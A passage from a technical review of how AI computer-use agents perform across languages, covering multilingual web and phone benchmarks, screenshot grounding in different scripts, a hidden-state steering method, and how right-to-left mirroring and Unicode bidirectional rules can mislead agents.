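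Huang and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias towards English. The direction is plausible, but the questions, page structures and amount of content all changed along with the language. The English scores are also so low that a fall would be hard to measure. If a site had 30 questions, an agent with a true success rate of 7% would get all of them wrong about 11% of the time.

The answers weren't fully reliable either, as human annotators judged only 87 of a sample of 100 to be correct. The paper dates from May 2026, but its agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the zeros are best read as a record of how older agents performed.

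*X-WebAgentBench* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier shopping benchmark, covers far more languages. It translates a simulated English shop and its shopping requests into 14 languages, with 200 requests in each. Its task score, out of 100, gives partial credit when a purchase meets some of the user's requirements, so it can't be read as a success rate.

GPT-4o averaged 37.1, scoring highest in Turkish (43.2) and lowest in Thai (18.5). Wang and colleagues put the gap with English at more than 20 points. However, they took the English score from another team's test of the original shop and simplified the shop for their own version, so the comparison is not matched. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual test of agents' performance and security, also criticizes benchmarks of this kind for using narrow, purpose-built agent setups instead of complete agent systems.

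The same benchmark also tested translating everything into English first. Google Translate raised the average score of the weaker model, Llama3-8B, from 4.7 to 8.5, but lowered GPT-4o's from 37.1 to 29.0. In Arabic, GPT-4o's score fell from 41.3 to 2.2. When agents had an optional translation tool, they never used it in any of the 14 languages. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but they still give developers a reason to test an agent together with any translator they plan to put in front of it.

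On phones, *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024), which also dates from the time of GPT-4o, compared 150 single-app tasks in English apps with 150 in Chinese apps. M3A, the best agent overall, succeeded on 64.0% of the English tasks and 44.7% of the Chinese ones. MobileAgentV2 did about equally well on both, with 43.3% and 44.0%. The checker agreed with human judges slightly less often in Chinese, but that is unlikely to explain M3A's 19-point fall.

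SPA-Bench attributes the lower success in Chinese both to the models' weaker Chinese and to the apps, which often had more complicated layouts, more animations, and more advertisements and pop-ups. Given how much two pop-ups hurt Gemini's performance in English, the differences between apps could be a large part of the cause.

### Scarce training data or harder sites?

If scarce training data were the main cause, the gap should remain when the websites are the same and be widest in the languages with the least text. The *LoWAgent* results mostly fit this explanation. Seven of the eight models score lowest in Amharic, and the eighth, GPT-6 Luna, does nearly as badly there as in Urdu. But for Gemini, Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-12B, the difference between Amharic and the next-lowest language could be due to chance. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar decline for five frontier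 models on matched tool-using tasks in 23 languages.

Other results fit less well with the explanation that agents do worse in languages with less training text. GPT-4o scored 42.1 in Swahili and 34.6 in German on X-WebAgentBench, although far more German text is available for training. Caciolai and colleagues found the largest losses in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, although Chinese and Japanese both have plenty of text. They attribute part of the problem to agents that, when calling a tool, overlook the different forms a name can take. Chen and colleagues also found a consistent gap between English and other languages, including French and Chinese, on matched phone screenshots.

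The Thai result may be due more to the shop's search box than to the model. GPT-4o made 3.6 searches per task in Thai, about twice its average across the languages. Thai doesn't normally put spaces between words, which can make a simple keyword search fail, so the agent may have kept searching because the results were poor.

The phone results also suggest that language alone does not explain the drop in success. M3A and MobileAgentV2 both ran on GPT-4o and were tested on the same Chinese apps, but only M3A did much worse than in English. The two agents read the screen differently. MobileAgentV2 relied on screenshots and text recognition. Another agent, T3A, relied on the accessibility tree, and its score fell by almost 11 points. T3A processed 22,000 tokens (units of text) per step in Chinese apps, compared with 12,400 for MobileAgentV2. A long, cluttered tree may be harder to use in any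 language.

Two language versions of a site can differ in difficulty even when their code is identical, because a search has to match translated product names and a filter has to accept local numerals. Translation errors can also add to the loss, and Caciolai and colleagues attribute about a third of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to them. But in the Urdu shop, Gemini completed 92% of the tasks and GPT-6 Luna completed 44%. Since the great majority of the tasks were solvable, most of GPT-6 Luna's loss there must come from the model. Its score on the Urdu forum didn't change, which suggests that it reads Urdu reasonably well but has trouble with particular things the shop requires. Scarce data probably explains much of the gap on the matched websites, but the effects of language and site can't be separated in the GTA and SPA-Bench results.

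It is also still unclear how much of the loss comes from the instruction and how much from the interface. On WindowsWorld, where only the language of the instruction changed, Li and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash completed 20.0% of the tasks in English and 17.1% in Chinese. This difference of 2.9 points could be chance, because with 181 tasks the margin of error on the difference is about eight points, though Li and colleagues describe it as a persistent gap.

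## Can agents read and locate controls in other scripts?

On most of the LoWAgent tasks, the agent picked a numbered link from a text list, so it didn't have to find the link on a screen. An agent that works from screenshots has to read a control's label and identify the control's position. Either step could be harder in Thai or Urdu than in English, even for a model that understands those languages well.

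### From pixels to a click

A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder typically cuts the screenshot into small square patches, often after shrinking it, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model processes these lists alongside the instruction and usually writes where to click as text, such as the coordinates (480, 320).

Those coordinates may not be pixels. AgentCPM-GUI, a phone agent that Zhang and colleagues trained, uses a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. For a screen $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the harness has to convert the model's point $(x, y)$:

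$$x_{\text{screen}} = \frac{x}{1000} \times W, \qquad y_{\text{screen}} = \frac{y}{1000} \times H$$

On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, the grid point (480, 320) corresponds to pixel (922, 346). A harness that treated the grid numbers as pixels would click more than 400 pixels too far left.

In *PointerBench*, a test of precise clicking, Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked for pixel coordinates, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a 0–1000 grid and scored 3.1%. Converting the same answers to pixels raised its score to 78.1%. A very low score in any language is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read the screen.

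Writing coordinates can also be difficult in itself. Khan and Khan cite an experiment on ordinary photographs in which Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right cell of an image 68.5% of the time when the cells had names, but only 20.0% when it had to give pixel coordinates.

Small targets are harder still. The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screenshot. When Li and colleagues cropped the image around OS-Atlas-7B's first guess and asked it again, its accuracy rose from 18.9% to 40.2% without additional training. The model could evidently find many of the targets once they were larger.

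A few percentage points of accuracy per click can make a large difference over a whole task. If 20 clicks must all land and the errors are independent, an agent that is 98% accurate has a 67% chance of making no mistakes, compared with 36% for an agent that is 95% accurate. Agents can notice a miss and try again, so the real loss should be smaller.

### How a script could make this harder

Several features of writing systems could plausibly cause trouble, although none of the experiments below measures their effects separately.

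Shrinking a screenshot makes dense characters harder to read. If its width and height are halved, a character 16 pixels high becomes 8 pixels high. A Latin "e" is still recognisable at that size, but 警, the first character of the Chinese word for "warning", has 19 strokes that can blur together. Other characters look very similar even when sharp. For example, 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer.

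Arabic letters join and change shape depending on their position in a word. Some, such as ب, ت and ث, differ only in their dots. In the Nastaliq style used for Urdu, the letters within a word also sit at different heights. Thai stacks vowels and tone marks above and below its consonants, and a single tone mark distinguishes มา ("come") from ม้า ("horse").

Chinese, Japanese and Thai normally have no spaces between words. This probably matters little for a button, because its border shows where the label begins and ends. It matters more when an agent has to click a particular word in a paragraph.

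Finally, a label may be rare in the training data. A model that has seen "Settings" beside a gear icon thousands of times can guess the word even when the text is blurred. The same model may have seen the Amharic equivalent only a few times, and could miss that label even when every letter is clear. Enlarging the image would help with blurred letters but not with an unfamiliar label. For that, the model would need more training examples.

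### Matched phone screenshots in six languages

MPR-GUI-Bench comes closest to a controlled test of reading screens in different scripts. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The questions cover eight skills. Four concern what controls do and what actions achieve, and two concern where things are on the screen. The other two, which Chen and colleagues call end-to-end skills, require the model to work out the user's goal from a series of screenshots.

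All seven models in the main comparison scored lower in Thai than in English. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B scored 87.1 in English and 75.7 in Thai. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 88.0 in English, 79.2 in Thai and 70.0 in Japanese.

The next table shows the seven models' average accuracy on each skill in English and the percentage-point change in three other languages.

| Skill | English | French | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
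| What a control does | 77.0% | −4.6 | −11.8 | −13.6 |
| How to operate a control | 89.8% | −4.5 | −10.8 | −14.2 |
| What an action will cause | 78.0% | −5.0 | −8.8 | −13.0 |
| Which actions reach a goal | 83.0% | −9.4 | −5.2 | −14.1 |
| Where an element is on the screen | 73.2% | −7.4 | −14.4 | −16.9 |
| Where an element is relative to another | 70.2% | −7.2 | −14.7 | −20.5 |
| The user's goal, from a long history | 75.4% | −3.4 | −8.0 | −9.1 |
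| The user's goal, from few clues | 61.1% | −1.7 | −8.3 | −4.9 |

Scores on the location skills drop the most in both Japanese and Thai. The models answer with phrases such as "upper left" instead of coordinates, but they still have to find the right element, and often two, so trouble reading labels would show up in these scores. The losses in French are generally smaller. French uses the Latin alphabet and also has plenty of training data, so this comparison can't show which of the two helps.

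The end-to-end results are much less reliable. Scores on the two end-to-end skills mostly move in steps of four points, which implies only about 25 questions per skill in each language, compared with about 350 for each of the other six skills. Yet these two skills make up 37% of the overall score. Gemini-1.5-Flash scored two points higher overall in Chinese than in English because it answered seven more end-to-end questions correctly, even though its average on the other six skills was 5.6 points lower.

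Some of the published totals also don't match the stated weights. Qwen's English score should be 85.3, which would make its loss in Thai about nine points instead of 11.

Gemini-2.5-Pro's low Japanese score may come more from a fault in the test run or in how the model formatted its answers than from trouble reading Japanese. On questions about what a control does, the model scored 81.6% in both French and Thai but only 53.4% in Japanese and 54.0% in Russian. The much weaker ShowUI-2B scored higher on the Japanese questions, at 57.3%.

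Mistranslated questions probably explain little of the gap. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 500 English questions into each language and back, then gave the back-translated questions to Qwen. Qwen's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.0% at worst. However, GPT-4o could have undone some of its own errors when translating back into English.

The screenshots were also easier than many that users would meet, because annotators kept only screens with almost the same layout in all six languages and discarded those that mixed languages. Chen and colleagues presented the benchmark in July 2026, but the strongest model they tested dates from 2025, and the open models in the main comparison have no more than about eight billion parameters. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

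### Shifting a model's internal state towards English

To narrow the gap, Chen and colleagues changed what happens inside the model while it answers. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The hidden state of the last token draws on everything before it, including the screenshot. For a Thai question, the method works as follows:

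1. The researchers collect matched questions that the model answers correctly in English and wrongly in Thai.
2. They run both versions, including the model's reasoning and answer, and record the last token's hidden state at one middle layer. They subtract the Thai state from the English one and store the difference. With it they store the hidden state for the Thai question and screenshot alone, which serves as a search key.
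3. When a new Thai question arrives, the method finds the stored keys most similar to its hidden state and averages their differences.
4. It adds a small multiple of this average to the current hidden state, restores the state's original length and lets the remaining layers finish.

If $h$ is the current hidden state, $\bar{v}$ the average difference and $\alpha$ the strength of the change, the new state is

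$$\tilde{h} = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h + \alpha \bar{v}}{\lVert h + \alpha \bar{v} \rVert}$$

The researchers used strengths between 0.06 and 0.12 at layers 12 to 18. The method needs no training and only ten stored examples for each of the six single-screenshot skills, none of them from the benchmark. But it needs access to hidden states, so outside researchers can't apply it to proprietary models.

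Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 6.5 points over six combinations of model and language, but applying the stated weights to their individual skill scores gives an average gain of about 4.2 points. On the six skills with many questions, the average gain is only 1.8 points. For InternVL2.5-8B in Thai, the reported gain of 3.7 points becomes a loss of 1.8.

Even a small gain would suggest that the model had taken in useful information from the Thai text but hadn't made full use of it. If the encoder had failed to capture the text at all, a shift towards English in a middle layer could hardly restore it. This explanation fits the earlier research the method builds on, which suggests that models do much of their reasoning in a form close to English.

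But the method helps least with locating elements, where the language gap is widest. It raised accuracy by less than one point on each location skill, compared with an average of 4.1 points on questions about what an action will cause. Much of the loss in locating elements may therefore arise earlier, when the model reads the screen.

Each stored difference also mixes language with correctness, because it contrasts a correct English answer with a wrong answer in the other language. Part of the gain could therefore come from pushing the model towards better reasoning in general. A useful control would build the same kind of memory from right and wrong English answers and apply it to English questions. If English scores rose just as much, the original gain would be weak evidence about language.

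### Finding links on Urdu pages

Khan and Khan tested clicking accuracy with 304 instructions for phone-sized pages from six Urdu news sites, counting a click as correct if it fell inside the target element. They compared models that use a screenshot with a text ranker that does not. The ranker scores each clickable element in the page structure against the instruction and clicks the centre of the best match. A typical page had about 25 clickable elements.

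| System | Full text quoted | Full text not quoted | All instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text ranker | 80.6% | 65.8% | 73.4% |
| Simple text matching | 84.5% | 30.2% | 57.9% |
| UI-TARS-2B | 40.0% | 18.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.9% | 14.1% | 23.7% |

The ranker has 279 million parameters, far fewer than either screenshot model, but it received the Urdu text directly, with exact positions, and had trained on thousands of examples from other Urdu sites. The two screenshot models had no such training for the test. The result is a good reason to give an agent the page structure when it is available, but it doesn't measure how much harder Urdu script is to read.

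The study can't measure that because it has no English control. Almost half of its instructions (149) also don't quote the target's full text. Of these, 101 ask for something like "the fourth link", and on those UI-TARS-2B scored 4.0% and Qwen 2.0%. These instructions would be hard in English too, because the count follows the order of links in the page's code, which a model with only a screenshot can't see.

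The 155 instructions that quote the full text are more relevant, because the model only has to find those words. UI-TARS-2B succeeded on 40.0% of them, while a simple text-matching program succeeded on 84.5%. Duplicate wording on the page can't explain most of this difference. Some targets share their text with another element, so a model could read the Urdu correctly and still click the wrong one, but the matching program faced the same duplicates.

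Qwen's score is low partly because it gave no usable point for 51 of the 304 instructions. On the rest, it succeeded only 28% of the time. The remaining failures could come from trouble reading Urdu or writing coordinates, or from the layout of crowded news pages. Dawn, one of the six publishers, also has an English edition, so comparing matched pages from the two editions would be a reasonable first step in separating these causes.

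### Chinese instructions on unchanged screens

ScreenSpot-Pro (Li et al.) changes only the language of the instruction, and the effect of Chinese depends heavily on the model. UGround-7B fell from 16.5% with English instructions to 7.7% with Chinese ones, so it evidently couldn't connect the Chinese requests to many buttons it could otherwise find. OS-Atlas-7B fell only from 18.9% to 16.8%, which could be chance. These models are old and did badly even in English, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

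A larger test seems to show the opposite. *VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) paired 6,166 instructions with screenshots from 97 apps and websites and tested models on them in both English and Chinese. On the basic tasks, 27 of the 30 models did better in Chinese. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, scored 72.5% in English and 81.3% in Chinese.

The likely reason is that more than half of the screenshots, 1,170 of 2,172, are in Chinese. A Chinese instruction can repeat the characters on a Chinese button, while an English one may require the model to translate. The scores fit this explanation: switching to Chinese instructions raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 14.9 points when the instruction named the element's text or type, but by only 4.2 when it described the element's appearance and 3.1 when it described its position. If this explanation is right, a match between the language of the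 instruction and that of the screen matters more than whether either is in English. Scoring the English and Chinese screens separately would test this directly.

Switching the instructions from English to Chinese also reversed some rankings. On the basic tasks, OpenCUA-32B led UI-TARS-7B with English instructions (69.6% to 58.1%) but trailed it with Chinese ones (61.7% to 67.2%).

Models were worse in Chinese at recognising that a target didn't exist. VenusBench-GD has 900 instructions that describe something missing from the screen, which models should decline. All 14 models that declined at least 10% of these in English declined fewer in Chinese. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 78.1% to 67.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 30.3% to 18.7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ambiguous instructions may explain some of the changes on their harder tasks. Still, an agent could locate real buttons more accurately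 in Chinese and also click more often when the requested target doesn't exist.

### Does training on Chinese apps help?

Results on CAGUI, a benchmark built from Chinese phone apps, suggest that agents can locate most controls in Chinese interfaces. AgentCPM-GUI, which Zhang and colleagues trained partly on such apps, found 79.1% of controls from a description of their function and 76.5% from their text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 59.8% and 59.3%.

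However, the test comes from the same collection of app data as the training examples, which gives AgentCPM-GUI an advantage. The test's answers also contain many errors. In a blind check of 500 CAGUI items, Zhou and colleagues' annotators judged 24.6% faulty, most often because the box around the target was badly placed.

AgentCPM-GUI also did worse in Chinese than in English on MPR-GUI-Bench, averaging 52.9% in Chinese and 63.8% in English across the six skills that use a single screenshot. Its training may have taught it to tap the right place in familiar kinds of apps without making it equally good at answering questions about Chinese screens.

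Another CAGUI result shows that a model can score very differently on locating text and transcribing it. Aguvis-7B matched AgentCPM-GUI at finding a given piece of Chinese text, but it succeeded only 0.2% of the time when asked to write out the text inside a marked box. A model that couldn't recognise Chinese characters would hardly have found the text so often, so Aguvis-7B probably failed because it was trained to output click positions rather than transcriptions.

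### Recent frontier models in European languages

PointerBench tests much stronger models. One of its three parts requires models to locate a precise position in a document, such as a word, a single letter or the gap between two words. Half of its 500 items are in English, and the rest are divided equally among German, French, Spanish, Italian and Dutch.

| Model | English | Five other languages | Difference in points |
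|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.6% | 69.6% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.6% | 66.8% | +7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.2% | 53.6% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.6% | 47.6% | +2.0 |

None of the four models scored lower outside English. With 250 items in each group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is more than eight points, so even Claude Opus 5's higher score outside English could be due to chance. On the LoWAgent websites, GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower in all four other languages than in English. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason not to treat "non-English" as a single condition.

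All six languages use the Latin alphabet, so the results don't show whether the same models can read dense, joined or stacked writing. Locating precise positions is already difficult for them in Latin text. Claude Fable 5 found 90.2% of the words but only 70.4% of the individual letters. Sacco and colleagues also found that no frontier model scored above 50% when placing the cursor immediately before, after or between words. An agent editing a Thai document would have to make the same kind of click, often without spaces to mark where words begin and end.

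## What does a right-to-left interface change for an agent?

All the languages in PointerBench are written from left to right. In Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Urdu, which are written from right to left, the characters in a line can appear in a different order from how the computer stores them, and most of the interface is mirrored.

### Stored order and displayed order

Computers normally store text in the order a person would type it. *Visual vs. logical ordering of text*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, explains that a browser works out the visual order only when it displays the text. Working out that order is easy if all the text runs in one direction, but Arabic and Hebrew text often contains numbers, English names and web addresses, which run left to right.

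The Unicode Consortium (2026), which maintains the standard for encoding the world's scripts, sets the rules for such text in the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, or UAX #9. In simplified form, the algorithm treats each paragraph as follows:

1. Every character has a class. Latin letters are strongly left-to-right, while Hebrew and Arabic letters are strongly right-to-left and have separate classes. Digits, hyphens, commas and currency signs are weak. Spaces and most other punctuation are neutral.
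2. The first strong character sets the direction of the paragraph, unless the application has already set it.
3. Weak and neutral characters take their direction from the text around them. A space between two Hebrew words, for example, becomes right-to-left. Where the two sides disagree, a neutral character follows the paragraph.
4. Each character receives a level, which is odd for right-to-left text and even for left-to-right text and numbers. The program reverses each run of characters at the highest level, then each run at the next level or above, and continues down to the lowest odd level.

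The Consortium's examples use capital letters to represent right-to-left characters. The stored sentence "IT IS A bmw 500, OK." appears on screen as ".KO ,bmw 500 A SI TI". The car's name and number still read from left to right, but the full stop is at the far left.

### How a phone number changes on the screen

Suppose that a message contains a word for "phone" followed by 555-1234. The hyphen has a different effect after Arabic letters than after Hebrew ones:

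| Step | After Arabic letters | After Hebrew letters |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (rule W2) | Become "Arabic numbers", even though they are written 0–9 | Stay "European numbers" |
| Hyphen (rules W4 and W6) | Becomes neutral | Joins the digits to form one number |
| Direction of the hyphen (rule N1) | Right-to-left, like the text around it | Already part of the number |
| Levels | 2 for 555, 1 for the hyphen, 2 for 1234 | 2 for the whole number |
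| Display | 1234-555 | 555-1234 |

The difference comes from rule W4, which joins a hyphen to the digits on both sides only if they are European numbers. In the Arabic case, the program reverses 555 and 1234 separately, then reverses the whole line. The second reversal puts the digits in each group back in order but leaves the groups swapped. In the Hebrew case, the program reverses the complete number twice, which leaves it unchanged.

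*Bidi Examples* (Whistler, 2022) gives the Unicode technical committee shorter cases. The string 12-3 appears as 3-12 among Arabic letters but stays 12-3 among Hebrew ones, while 12,3 keeps its order in both.

The same rules reorder other formats. A space is always neutral, so 555 1234 appears as 1234 555 after Hebrew letters too. The date 2026-12-05 appears as 05-12-2026 after Arabic letters. That looks like an ordinary date, and a reader who puts the month first would take it for 12 May.

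### What an agent would read, copy or type wrongly

An agent working from a screenshot could read 1234-555 accurately and still enter the wrong number in a customer record. If it copied the text or read the page structure, it would get the correct number, 555-1234. Better vision would not prevent this error, because the screen does show 1234-555.

The agent can't fix this by always swapping the groups of digits, because developers can isolate a number from the surrounding text so that it keeps its order. Mozilla's *RTL Guidelines* for Firefox developers call for this treatment for phone numbers, web addresses, file paths, code, usernames and passwords. If a screenshot shows 1234-555 beside an Arabic word, the actual number could therefore be 1234-555 or 555-1234. Free text such as emails and notes is probably riskier than a dedicated phone field, where no Arabic letters come before the digits.

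Checking the result visually can also mislead the agent. If it correctly types 555-1234 into an Arabic message, the next screenshot may show 1234-555, and the agent might then "correct" a number that was right. Searching for 1234-555 would also miss the stored number. Microsoft's *Using right-to-left languages in Office* explains that the Find feature follows the order in which the user typed the text.

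Program code that contains right-to-left text can appear to mean something different from what it does. If AB stands for a Hebrew variable name, a plain left-to-right editor displays the stored line `x + AB == 1` as `x + 1 == BA`. The line then appears to compare x + 1 with AB, although the program compares x + AB with 1.

Copying text is safer than reading it from the screen, but the copied text can include invisible characters. Microsoft's *Design your app for bidirectional text* provides code that adds invisible direction marks to some strings. Without them, the band name "The Contoso Band." would appear as ".The Contoso Band" in a right-to-left app. Under the Unicode rules, programs should ignore these marks when they compare text. A checker that requires an exact match could reject a correct answer unless it removes the marks first.

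### Which parts of the interface reverse

Mirroring means reversing an interface horizontally for a right-to-left language. Apple's *Right to left* and Google's Material Design guide tell developers to reverse the general layout but leave some elements unchanged. The table combines their advice with Mozilla's and Microsoft's.

| Element | In a right-to-left interface |
|---|---|
| Sidebars, menus and text alignment | Reversed |
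| Page navigation | Back points right and forward points left |
| Dialog buttons such as OK and Cancel | Reversed order |
| Sliders for settings | Reversed |
| Vertical scroll bar | On the left |
| Media playback buttons | Unchanged |
| Clocks and circular refresh arrows | Unchanged |
| Digits within a number | Unchanged |
| Logos and photographs | Unchanged |
| Controls that mean a physical direction, such as "to the right" | Unchanged |

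In a right-to-left interface, a music app can have a back button that points right and a previous-track button that points left. Microsoft acknowledges this conflict in its music app example.

The guides differ on charts and leave some icons to the designer. Material Design leaves charts unmirrored, while Wikimedia's *Bidirectionality* exempts a chart from mirroring only if mirroring could cause people to misread it. For the undo and redo arrows in Google Docs, which are both curved and horizontal, Material Design lets designers choose which direction to follow.

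Many screens also mix the two layouts. If a user chooses Arabic for Office but keeps Windows in English, the Office menus run from right to left while the Close button stays in the upper right. If Windows is also in Arabic, the button moves to the upper left. An agent told only that the computer is in Arabic can't predict where the button will be.

### Where a button goes

If a window starts $a$ pixels from the left of the screen and is $w$ pixels wide, full mirroring moves a point at $x$ to

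$$x' = 2a + w - x$$

while its height on the screen stays the same. For a window that fills a screen 1,440 pixels wide, $a$ is zero, so a button centred at $x = 160$ moves to $x = 1{,}280$. An agent that clicked the English position would miss by 1,120 pixels.

In a smaller window that runs from $x = 200$ to $x = 1{,}000$, a button at $x = 300$ moves to $x = 900$. Mirroring the whole screen would put it at $x = 1{,}140$, outside the window. A harness therefore can't adapt an English script by reversing every coordinate across the screen. Even within one window, it would have to keep the original coordinates for controls that aren't mirrored.

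An agent that takes a new screenshot before each click doesn't need this formula, because it can look for the button in its new place. The risk is greater for recorded clicks, saved positions and any habits a model has picked up from mostly English screens. A misplaced click may also press the wrong button. If Back and Next sit at opposite ends of a window, mirroring swaps them, so a click in the English position for Next presses Back.

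### Sliders, swipes and scrolling

An agent can set a reversed slider to a plausible but wrong value. Suppose a volume slider runs from $x = 400$ to $x = 900$ and the user wants 30%. In an English interface, the agent clicks at $x = 550$. On a reversed slider, the same click sets the volume to 70%. The error disappears at 50%, so a test that uses only the midpoint would miss it. Reading the value after the click would catch the mistake.

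Swipes reverse too. In Material Design's example, users swipe left to reveal more tabs in English, but right in the mirrored version. According to Microsoft's documentation for Windows Forms, a toolkit for desktop programs, the handle of the horizontal scroll bar starts on the right in a right-to-left layout. An agent that scrolls right to look for more columns would see no change and might conclude that there are no more.

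The Tab key is probably safer than the arrow keys for moving between controls. Tab moves to the next control in both left-to-right and right-to-left interfaces, though in a right-to-left interface that control is usually to the left. Arrow keys should move the selection in the direction they point, and Mozilla tells testers to suspect a bug if pressing Left selects an item on the right. An agent that has learned to press Right to select the next tab would therefore need to press Left in a right-to-left interface.

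### Moving through and selecting text

The effect of an arrow key within text depends on the program. Some programs use visual movement, in which Right always moves the caret (the text cursor) to the right, while others use logical movement, which follows the order in which the characters are stored. Unity's *Cursor movement*, documentation for a game-development program, describes how pressing Left moves the caret leftwards through Arabic text, then makes it jump to the leftmost letter of an English phrase and move rightwards through it.

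Selecting text can follow a different rule from moving the caret. In a bug report for Safari's browser engine (WebKit, 2019), developers noted that the arrow keys alone followed the direction on screen, but Shift with an arrow key followed the order in which the text is stored. An old Mozilla report describes similar behaviour in Firefox, where Ctrl+Shift+Right selected the word to the left. Bandaru, a Microsoft engineer, describes an optional setting in Chromium, the basis of Chrome and Edge, that makes the arrow keys follow the direction on screen but leaves Shift+Arrow following the stored order.

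An agent that selects a word with the keyboard and types over it could therefore replace the wrong one. A screenshot taken between selecting and typing would show the problem.

Mouse clicks are also ambiguous where the text changes direction. *Bidi editing*, a page by Uri on Mozilla's wiki, gives the example of stored text that appears as "latinWERBEHmore", where the capitals stand for Hebrew letters. The gap between the "n" and the "W" matches two positions in the stored text, one just after the "n", where the Hebrew word starts, and one just after the "W", where it ends. If an agent clicks there and types, the new text could go before or after the entire Hebrew word.

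Dragging can be ambiguous too, because text that is stored continuously may appear as two separate pieces on the screen. Old coordinates can stop working after an edit. Where Office sets the direction from the content, changing the first strongly directional character from Arabic to English changes the reading order and moves the text to the other side. An agent that adds an English product name to the start of a line would need a new screenshot before clicking in that line.

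### Spreadsheet columns and spatial instructions

Excel has a setting that puts the row labels on the right and runs the columns from right to left, according to *What Next?* (2026), a note from the spreadsheet software maker EasyXLS. ONLYOFFICE's *How to change text direction in Excel (rotate or RTL)* (2025) describes a similar option in its own office suite that also changes cursor movement.

Cells keep their names, but C5 is now in the third column from the right. If the sheet fills a 1,440-pixel screen with 40 pixels for row labels and 100 pixels per column, the centre of column C moves from $x = 290$ to $x = 1{,}150$. A click at the English position would land in column L, so the agent in the earlier spreadsheet example would enter the June total nine columns from where it belongs. Typing C5 into the box that jumps to a cell would work in both layouts.

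Mirroring the interface can also change what an instruction means. "The first column" is column A in both versions, although the agent has to look for it on the right in the mirrored one. But "the leftmost column" is column A in the English sheet and the last visible column in the mirrored sheet. Translating "leftmost" literally therefore changes the task, and an agent that follows the instruction correctly will fail if the checker still expects column A.

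### What people expect from a mirrored interface

Goldenberg and Tractinsky (2021), in *Towards the Right Direction in BiDirectional User Interfaces*, informally reviewed the top 200 websites in Israel with a Hebrew interface. They found dozens of elements that ran left to right on some sites and right to left on others, and studied 32 of the most frequent more closely. The guidelines and standards they checked contained no specific advice on 20 of these.

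They then surveyed 234 people, almost all native Hebrew speakers, about 27 elements. Most questions showed two versions and asked which was more convenient. Respondents preferred the left-to-right version of 13 elements and the right-to-left version of eight, with no clear preference for the other six. Although the guidelines recommend reversing sliders, 90% preferred an unreversed one. Preferences matched the guidelines for only three of the seven elements that the guidelines covered.

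Even these users disagreed about what some elements meant. In a star rating, 62% took the far left to be the highest value, while the rest read it the other way. For a sale labelled "3+1", 85% understood "buy three, get one free", although Hebrew reading order would suggest buying one and getting three. Goldenberg and Tractinsky think respondents probably relied on common sense and experience of similar offers.

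The survey measured preferences and interpretations, not mistakes during real tasks. More than half of the respondents (129) had professional experience in interface design or programming, and the results may not apply to Arabic or Urdu. Still, the results are a good reason not to train an agent to assume that everything reverses. They also make a human baseline important, because many Hebrew speakers may misread an ambiguous star rating the same way an agent does.

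### Faults in charting tools and media players

Software can also make the same task harder in Arabic. For *Designing Within the Lines* (2026), Alebri, Rakotondravony and colleagues loaded an Arabic dataset about books into seven charting tools: Excel, Tableau, Power BI, Flourish, Datawrapper, Google Sheets and RAWGraphs. They made bar charts, line charts and maps using the default settings, once with Western digits and once with the Eastern Arabic digits common in many Arab countries.

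Five of the tools offered some form of mirroring. Excel and Datawrapper could reverse both axes, while Google Sheets could reverse only the horizontal one. Power BI could move the vertical axis to the other side, and Flourish changed only the direction of text and icons. The setting is called "Categories in reverse order" in Excel, while Datawrapper users have to choose an output locale. Some tools also treated Eastern Arabic digits as text. Excel performed best overall.

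Alebri and colleagues also interviewed 11 Arabic-speaking practitioners. One said that a chart another journalist could make in 10 minutes would take her more than a couple of hours. An agent given the same request in English and Arabic may therefore need many more steps in Arabic, even if it understands both languages equally well. A lower success rate in Arabic would then be partly due to the charting tool rather than the agent.

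Developers often reverse media controls that should stay the same in right-to-left interfaces. VideoLAN's *Audio and video player controls flipped if locale is right-to-left* reports that a beta version of VLC for Android mirrored both its timeline and its buttons. A GNOME report describes media icons pointing backwards in GTK, a toolkit for Linux programs. *VideoJS timeline progress bar should not be flipped in RTL mode* records a fix for a reversed video timeline in Moodle, a learning platform.

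A reversed timeline can be intentional. *Video controls are reversed in RTL context* (rnicoletti), a report on Mozilla's discontinued phone system, describes a specification that leaves the playback buttons unchanged but reverses the progress indicator. Material Design leaves both unchanged. An agent skipping to the last minute of a video can't rely on either convention, so it should check the displayed time after clicking.

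These reports prove that the faults existed in particular versions, but not how common they are or whether current versions still have them.

### Agents on right-to-left screens

The wrong phone number, the slider at 70% and the total in column L are errors predicted from how software works, not observed in agent runs. The agent results on right-to-left languages described so far can't confirm these predictions, because Khan and Khan's test of clicks on Urdu pages had no English control and LoWAgent's Urdu tasks were text-based, with no mirrored screen.

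macOSWorld's mirrored Arabic desktop is a more direct test, but a gap between Arabic and English there would combine the effects of language, script and layout. A web page can separate them fairly cheaply. Setting an English page's direction to right-to-left mirrors much of a well-built layout while leaving the words in English, so a drop in success would come mainly from the layout. The phone-number error needs a different test, with real Arabic letters before the digits and a checker that examines the stored number.

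## What happens when an agent types through an input method?

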